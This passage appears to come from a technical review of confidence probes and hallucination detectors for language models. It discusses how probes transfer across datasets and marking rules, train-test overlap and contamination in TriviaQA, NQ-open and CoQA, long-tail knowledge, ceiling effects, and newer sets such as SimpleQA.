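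Probes must learn more than a question's subject and answer type. When Orgad and colleagues used a TriviaQA probe to choose among 30 answers to the same question, its choices were more accurate than a random choice, the most common answer or the model's default answer. A probe that had learned only about questions would have no basis for preferring one of the 30. The Movies dataset also supports this, because every question in it asks who played a certain character in a certain film. A probe can't succeed there by recognising a difficult subject or an unusual answer type, though it might still recognise an obscure film.

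Answer length has largely not been tested as an explanation. A probe at the exact answer token has no access to how much the model writes afterwards, but a long introduction before the answer can still influence it. Comparing the probe with a predictor that uses only answer length, on the new dataset, would test this explanation.

#### Gaps in knowledge and errors of reading

Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have separate internal signals of truth for different skills. If so, a probe trained on closed-book questions should do poorly on tests of reading. Their HotpotQA tests are a good check of this because they used the dataset both with and without its supporting documents. Moving a probe between the two versions changes the skill being tested but keeps the subjects and answer types much the same. The successful transfers they name include HotpotQA without the documents, but not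 with them.

CHORD reached nearly the same AUROC on CoQA as on TriviaQA, which is evidence against a complete separation. The simpler detectors also performed about equally well on both. However, a detector trained on six benchmarks may have learned several signals instead of a common one. Training on closed-book questions alone, then adding one reading dataset, would help distinguish these possibilities.

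Two experiments show that confidence predictors respond when a model is given a helpful text. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when they supplied an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Kossen and colleagues added supporting text to TriviaQA questions for Llama-2-7B. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and the probe correctly predicted lower semantic entropy, although it had been trained only on questions without texts. Both results concern the average change, so they don't rule out a predictor that gives higher confidence whenever a relevant article is present, even if the model has misread it.

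#### Different marking rules

A probe trained under one marking rule may fail under another because the same answer can be labeled differently. Suresh and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, while Deng and colleagues counted them as truthful. If a probe learned from the first set of labels to flag "I don't know" as a hallucination, those flags would count as errors under the second.

Confidence predictors can transfer poorly even when every dataset is marked by the same rule. Kossen and colleagues used word-overlap F1 to mark short answers on all four of their datasets, and the probes trained on correctness still fell behind on unfamiliar datasets. However, the same rule can make different errors on different datasets, for instance because TriviaQA's answer keys list more aliases than NQ-open's.

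Semantic entropy probes aren't trained on correctness labels, so they can't learn the errors of the rule used to mark answers. This might partly explain why they transferred better than correctness probes in the original test. For Llama-2-70B, their lead was 0.08 on short answers marked by word overlap, but only 0.02 on sentences marked by GPT-4. Less accurate labels from word overlap could have made the correctness probes worse on the short answers, but the difference in answer length could also explain the change.

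The same reasoning could explain the opposite result from Suresh and colleagues. They graded answers on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions with a word-overlap rule that penalises long answers. A detector trained on those labels could learn the penalty on one dataset and benefit from it on the other, while a semantic entropy probe could not. Grading both datasets with the same rule can therefore make transfer look better than it is.

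None of these experiments changes only the marking rule. Researchers could do this with fairly little work by keeping the same answers and activations, labelling the answers with both word overlap and an LLM judge, and training a probe on each set of labels. If a probe did much worse on the same dataset when scored against the other rule's labels, it would have learned something about the rule used to train it. Researchers could then measure transfer between datasets again, using labels that people had checked.

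### Long answers and specialised subjects

The BioASQ results show that some of what a probe learns from general questions can apply to a specialised field. However, SINdex, the untrained score based on agreement among ten samples, outperformed the best transferred probe on BioASQ for all four models, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.81. The probe's advantage is that it needs little computation, which Yao and colleagues put at under 2% of that used to generate the answer. Law, engineering and other fields would need their own tests, since their questions and typical errors may differ from those in biomedicine.

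There is less evidence about long answers. The "long" answers that Kossen and colleagues tested were single sentences of about 100 characters, compared with about 15 for the short ones. If a medical report contained dozens of claims, a reader could not use a single probability to decide which claims to check. A probe at the exact answer token would also be hard to apply, because a report has no single exact answer. Someone would first have to divide the report into claims and decide where to read the activations for each.

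Anyone planning to use a trained probe in a new field should first label a few hundred answers from that field. The labels would show whether the probe ranks answers better than an untrained score that takes similar compute, and would let the user choose a new cut-off. The sample should be larger if the model makes few errors.

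## Questions models have already seen, and scores near the ceiling

One TriviaQA test question asks what a hygrometer measures. A model might correctly answer "humidity" for any of three reasons:

1. It trained on TriviaQA's own training questions, one of which asks the same thing in slightly different words.
2. The test question and its answer were in the web text from which it learned. This is contamination.
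3. It learned from ordinary pages that describe hygrometers.

The first two are faults of the test, while the third is what a closed-book test is meant to measure. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, counting a verbatim copy of a test question as contamination but not other text that states the same fact.

Memorised answers can inflate a confidence score's AUROC as well as the model's accuracy. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.75 on new questions, but the model has memorised 30% of its right answers and is more certain of them than of any error. Every pair of a memorised answer and an error is then ranked correctly, so the measured AUROC is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.825 instead of 0.75.

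### Near-duplicates in the training questions

The standard versions of TriviaQA and NQ-open divide their questions at random, so if two quiz writers or two Google users asked the same thing, one version could be in the training set and the other in the test set. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured how often this happened, using the 3,610 NQ-open questions and the 11,313 questions in TriviaQA's unfiltered development set. These are largely the questions that reliability researchers use.

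Three experts checked 1,000 randomly chosen test questions from each dataset to see whether any repeated a training question. For each test question, they searched up to 50 training questions that software had listed as having a similar answer. They found at least one that asked the same thing for 33.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 32.5% of the NQ-open questions. When two people checked the same 100 examples, they agreed on 93.

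Most of the repeats are obvious. In a sample of 100 pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words. Spotting another 14 took some skill at recognising paraphrases, and the other 5 took more. In one TriviaQA pair, Lindisfarne is the answer both to where St Aidan and St Cuthbert lived and to which English island shares its name with a 1970s folk-rock band.

Many more test questions share only an answer with a training question. Including the near-duplicates, 71.7% of TriviaQA's test questions and 63.6% of NQ-open's have an answer that also appears in the training set. TriviaQA's longer alias lists make a match more likely.

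The table shows exact-match scores for programs trained on each dataset's own training questions. T5 and BART answered from memory, while FiD searched Wikipedia first. The nearest-neighbour program found the most similar training question and copied its answer.

| Program and dataset | All test questions | Near-duplicate in training | Only the answer in training | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, NQ-open | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
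| BART, NQ-open | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| BART, TriviaQA | 26.7% | 67.3% | 16.3% | 0.8% |
| FiD, NQ-open | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| FiD, TriviaQA | 67.6% | 87.5% | 66.9% | 42.8% |
| Nearest neighbour, TriviaQA | 28.9% | 81.5% | 11.2% | 0% |

BART did worse on TriviaQA than the program that only copied answers, and it got almost no questions right when the answer was new. Based on how common near-duplicate questions are, they accounted for about 70% of T5's right answers on NQ-open and a little under half of FiD's.

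Memorisation doesn't explain the whole drop. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, are less likely to appear in the last column, so the questions there may be harder anyway. FiD's score on NQ-open fell from 48.3% to 34.5% between the last two columns, even though it could look up the facts.

A chatbot given ten solved questions in its prompt has not trained on the other 79,000 training questions, unless its developers included them in its training data. For current models, the overlap between training and test questions therefore matters most when researchers train a probe on the first set and test it on the second. A model that gets a training question wrong will probably also get its near-duplicate in the test set wrong, so the probe can succeed by recognising the question.

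The risk depends on how many training questions the probe uses. NQ-open test questions that have near-duplicates in the training set have 2.8 on average. A random 5,000 of the 79,168 training questions would include a near-duplicate of only about 5% of the test questions, while the full set includes one for about a third. Lewis and colleagues released their annotations, so researchers can report results separately for questions without a near-duplicate.

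### Checks for contamination

Researchers usually check for contamination by searching a model's training text for runs of words from the test questions. They then compare the model's score on all the questions with its score on the "clean" ones, for which the search found little or no overlap. If the model scores 70% overall and 66% on the clean questions, the estimated gain from contamination is 4 points.

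Singh and colleagues applied several versions of this check to four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models, whose training text they had access to. The version that worked best overall uses the longest run of at least eight tokens that a test item shares with the training text. With this version, all seven models showed a statistically significant gain on TriviaQA, but only one did on Natural Questions. The larger Llama models gained less on TriviaQA than the smaller ones, possibly because they could already answer most of the questions.

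*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a similar result for Natural Questions. It classed 52% of the dataset as contaminated but found virtually no effect on the score. A matching run of eight tokens can be a common phrase and may appear without the answer, so many of these matches probably didn't help the model.

Earlier checks had mostly found small effects. According to Singh and colleagues' overview, GPT-3's developers estimated gains of 1 to 2.8 points for a group of datasets including CoQA and Natural Questions, and of at most 0.9 for a group including TriviaQA. Llama 2's developers found no effect on TriviaQA or Natural Questions. Singh and colleagues argue that such checks missed contamination because they required longer matches.

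The finding for TriviaQA is only moderate evidence that the models benefited from seeing the test questions. Questions whose wording appears on the web are probably about well-known facts, so a model might do better on them even without having seen a copy. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Settling this would require retraining a model without the matching text, which is expensive.

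*Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched large collections of web text for 500 passages from CoQA. It counted a passage as present if at least 80% of its 50-character pieces appeared somewhere in the collection. It found 18.4% of the passages in DCLM-baseline (a filtered collection often used for training), 8.0% in the Pile (an older collection), and 7.4% and 8.8% in two web crawls from early 2025. The true shares could be higher because the search required exact matches, including capitalization.

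These figures concern the passages, not the questions. A model that has seen a news article has not necessarily seen the crowd workers' questions about it. It may have learned facts from the article, which makes CoQA less purely a test of reading, but this is a milder problem than having seen the answers.

### Why a clean check is hard

TriviaQA's questions were on public quiz sites before the dataset existed. A developer can exclude the dataset's own files from the training text, but that text may still contain the original pages or copies of them.

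Software that removes test questions from training data has to distinguish them from ordinary phrases. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes removing runs of 8 to 13 words that also occur in a group of benchmarks, including TriviaQA, unless the run occurs more than 10,000 times. When the researchers inspected examples, they found that the runs changed from test content to common phrases at around 300 occurrences. The higher cutoff therefore removes some harmless text to be safe.

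The answers in Natural Questions come from Wikipedia pages, and developers routinely train models on Wikipedia. Finding the page that holds an answer in the training data shows only that the model had a chance to learn the fact. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports an audit of 12 benchmarks in which three had noticeably more matches than the rest. The matches came from encyclopedic passages that accompany the questions and did not reveal the answers.

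The result can also depend heavily on which text researchers search. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, and *Infini-gram mini* found 2.7% of them in one web crawl from early 2025 and 33.0% in another. So a low figure for one crawl is weak evidence that a model trained on several crawls has not seen the passages.

Searches for exact wording also miss paraphrases. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that paraphrased material from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had entered the model's training data. The developers tracked the model's scores during training but did not notice the problem, because the slow rise looked like real progress. This problem may grow as developers train on more text written by other models, which can reword quiz questions they have seen. About 10 trillion of the tokens used to train the models in *K2-Horizon*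 (2026) were synthetic.

Quiz-style training text can match a benchmark without containing a copied question. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) lists matches between training data and a spoken version of TriviaQA. One matching training text is a question about the definition of "vitreous", with an explanation that the word comes from the Latin for "of glass". A model learns facts from such a text much as it would from a dictionary, even though the text is written as a question and answer.

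The faults in TriviaQA's answer keys also offer an easy way to test whether a model has already seen the questions. If a model is asked which vegetable an ancient Egyptian swore on and answers "onion its round shape symbolized eternity", it was almost certainly trained on text from the quiz site or the dataset. Outdated answers are less useful, since a model could have learned them from old news.

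### Common facts and rare facts

A model can answer a test question correctly even if the question was not in its training text, and it is more likely to do so if the relevant fact appears there often. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this on TriviaQA and Natural Questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For every question in which software could identify a main subject and an answer, they counted the training documents that mention both. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

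On TriviaQA, the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained about 10 relevant documents per question, and more than 55% when it contained about 10,000. The pattern was the same for other models and on Natural Questions.

The count is rough, because a page can mention Dante and Florence without saying he was born there. The researchers read one document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

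Questions about rare facts were not harder to answer from a text. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by looking at how well the annotators of Natural Questions, who could see the Wikipedia page, agreed with one another. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest documents, and language models given the right paragraph showed a similar pattern.

The strongest evidence comes from retraining a model without the relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues sampled 100 TriviaQA questions at each level of frequency and deleted every document that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, which removed about 30% of the training text. They then trained a new model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. It did much worse than a model trained on the full text on questions that originally had many such documents, and about the same on questions that had few, which neither model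 answered well.

The researchers also estimated how large a model would have to be to match people on the Natural Questions items that have fewer than 100 relevant documents. Extending the trend for BLOOM gave more than 10¹⁸ parameters, several million times the size of the largest model they tested. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, and it assumes that nothing except size improves. The qualitative finding has held up better. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger of two models scored well above the smaller one on tests of knowledge, though both improved when allowed more reasoning. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that larger models have improved average performance but still fail on rare facts.

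A confidence score could do well on TriviaQA largely by detecting whether the subject is famous. That is useful, but it would not help a user whose questions are all about obscure subjects. Models trained by different developers may also lack the same facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections of training text and found that the document counts for TriviaQA questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between collections. Comparing two models' answers may therefore help least on rare facts, which neither model is likely to have seen often in training.

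### Current scores

Strong models score near the ceiling on TriviaQA and CoQA. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 95.6% of questions correctly in Estienne and colleagues' hand-marked TriviaQA test, and GPT-5-mini did equally well in Wang and Zhang's CoQA test. Both models are older than the best ones available in December 2026, which probably make even fewer errors.

Scores for models without chat training are lower. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 83.3% on TriviaQA for a large base model shown five solved examples. Models seem to make more errors on NQ-open, where gpt-3.5-turbo scored 63% in Lin and colleagues' test. But because NQ-open has ambiguous questions and wrong answers in its answer key, even a perfectly informed model would score well below 100%.

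Some developers no longer report results on any of the three datasets. *K2-Horizon* lists tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and following instructions for its base models, but none of the three datasets.

Scores also depend on the form of the test. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-5.2 and three smaller models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. It marks their answers by exact match and by a second method, in which GPT-5-mini extracts a single answer from the reply and software checks whether that extract contains an accepted answer. Extracting one answer prevents a model from passing by listing many guesses.

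On CoQA, the test format can affect scores more than the choice of model. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives multiple-choice and written-answer scores for 12 base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Model | CoQA, multiple choice | CoQA, free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 92.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.7 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.5 | 40.5 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 87.6 | 37.8 |

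Multiple choice is easier than free answers, partly because a model can guess. But Qwen2.5 scored slightly higher than Olmo 3 on multiple choice and 32 points lower on free answers, so it probably understood the passages about as well as Olmo 3 did and worded its answers in ways the marking rule penalised. A study that counted all those lost points as errors would mostly test whether a confidence score predicts wording.

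### Too few errors to measure

A model with 95% accuracy makes only 50 errors in 1,000 questions, and AUROC compares those errors with the correct answers. The table uses a standard approximation to show how precisely 1,000 questions can measure a true AUROC of 0.80.

| Model's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 questions | Likely range of the measured AUROC (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
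| 80% | 200 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 90% | 100 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 95% | 50 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.63 to 0.97 |

When a model is 95% accurate, two confidence scores with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.83 could easily be equally good if each AUROC was measured on a separate sample. Testing both scores on the same answers makes the comparison more precise, because the mix of easy and hard errors is then the same for both.

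A larger test also helps. At 95% accuracy, it takes about 7,400 questions to get the precision that 1,000 give at 50%. TriviaQA's validation set is large enough, with 9,960 questions. CoQA's development set gives less precision than its size suggests, because many questions share a passage. Adding questions doesn't solve the problem of faulty answer keys, which account for a growing share of the apparent errors as accuracy rises.

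Researchers keep using small models partly because they avoid this difficulty. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) tests six small models without supporting texts. The table shows results for four of the models on the older question sets and on PopQA and SimpleQA, two newer sets of factual questions.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-open | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8% | 36.7% | 18.5% | 2.2% |
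| Qwen3-4B | 52.3% | 24.8% | 17.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74.7% | 44.9% | 32.0% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.8% | 33.2% | 18.9% | 2.0% |

On TriviaQA's 9,960 validation questions, Llama-3.1-8B would make about 2,500 errors, enough to estimate AUROC precisely. Valjakka and colleagues confirmed through human marking that small models make many errors, finding false claims in 30.3% of the TriviaQA answers from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

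Even small models may not stay far below the ceiling. In *Beyond Math and Code*, a short additional training run of 100 steps raised Llama-3.1-8B's TriviaQA score from 74.7% to 81.5%. The training rewarded answers that a collection of text supports.

The drawback of testing on a small model is that its errors may differ from those of a strong one. A small model often answers wrongly because it has not learned the fact. A strong model knows most of the facts in TriviaQA, so more of its remaining errors may be disputes about what the question means or learned falsehoods, which agreement scores tend to miss. A confidence score that works on Llama-3.1-8B therefore needs a separate test on a stronger model.

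### SimpleQA and other newer sets

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 to test short factual answers from strong models. Paid trainers wrote its 4,326 questions and had to choose facts with a single answer that would not change over time. A second trainer answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept only those on which the two agreed. These steps address several faults of the older datasets, including ambiguity and outdated answers. The marking also separates wrong answers from refusals.

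The trainers made the questions hard by keeping only those for which at least one answer from an OpenAI model of the time was wrong. GPT-4o answered fewer than half of them correctly at release. This selection leaves plenty of errors to study, but it makes the questions unrepresentative of what people ask. It may also favour other developers' models, which may get different questions wrong. AUROC is likely to be lower than on an ordinary mix of questions, because the selection removes many easy questions that a model answers correctly and confidently.

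Small models score near zero on SimpleQA, which is the opposite of the problem with TriviaQA. Qwen3-14B scores 2.0%, or about 87 right answers. If a judge also accepted 1% of the wrong answers, a third of the accepted answers would be wrong, and a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as about 0.70.

SimpleQA Verified, which Google researchers published in 2025, is a revised selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. They removed near-duplicates, corrected or dropped doubtful answer keys and balanced the topics. The best model in their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below 60 out of 100. The answer keys are more trustworthy than SimpleQA's, but because the set is smaller, models will sooner make too few errors on it as they improve. Like SimpleQA, it also consists of questions selected to be hard for older OpenAI models.

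Software generated PopQA's questions from a database of facts. Each question comes with a measure of its subject's popularity, so researchers can directly compare how models do on common and rare facts. The small models in the table got between 18% and 32% right, which leaves a reasonable number of both right and wrong answers. However, the questions lack natural wording because they follow a few fixed templates.

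New datasets do not stay unseen for long. *Infini-gram mini* found none of the 30 questions from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, in two older collections of text, but found three in a web crawl from early 2025. SimpleQA's questions and answers have been public since 2024, so newer models' results on it need the same checks as their TriviaQA results.

For closed-book tests of strong models, SimpleQA Verified is probably a better choice than TriviaQA if the models cannot search the web. SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified and PopQA cannot replace CoQA, because none of them includes a passage or a conversation.
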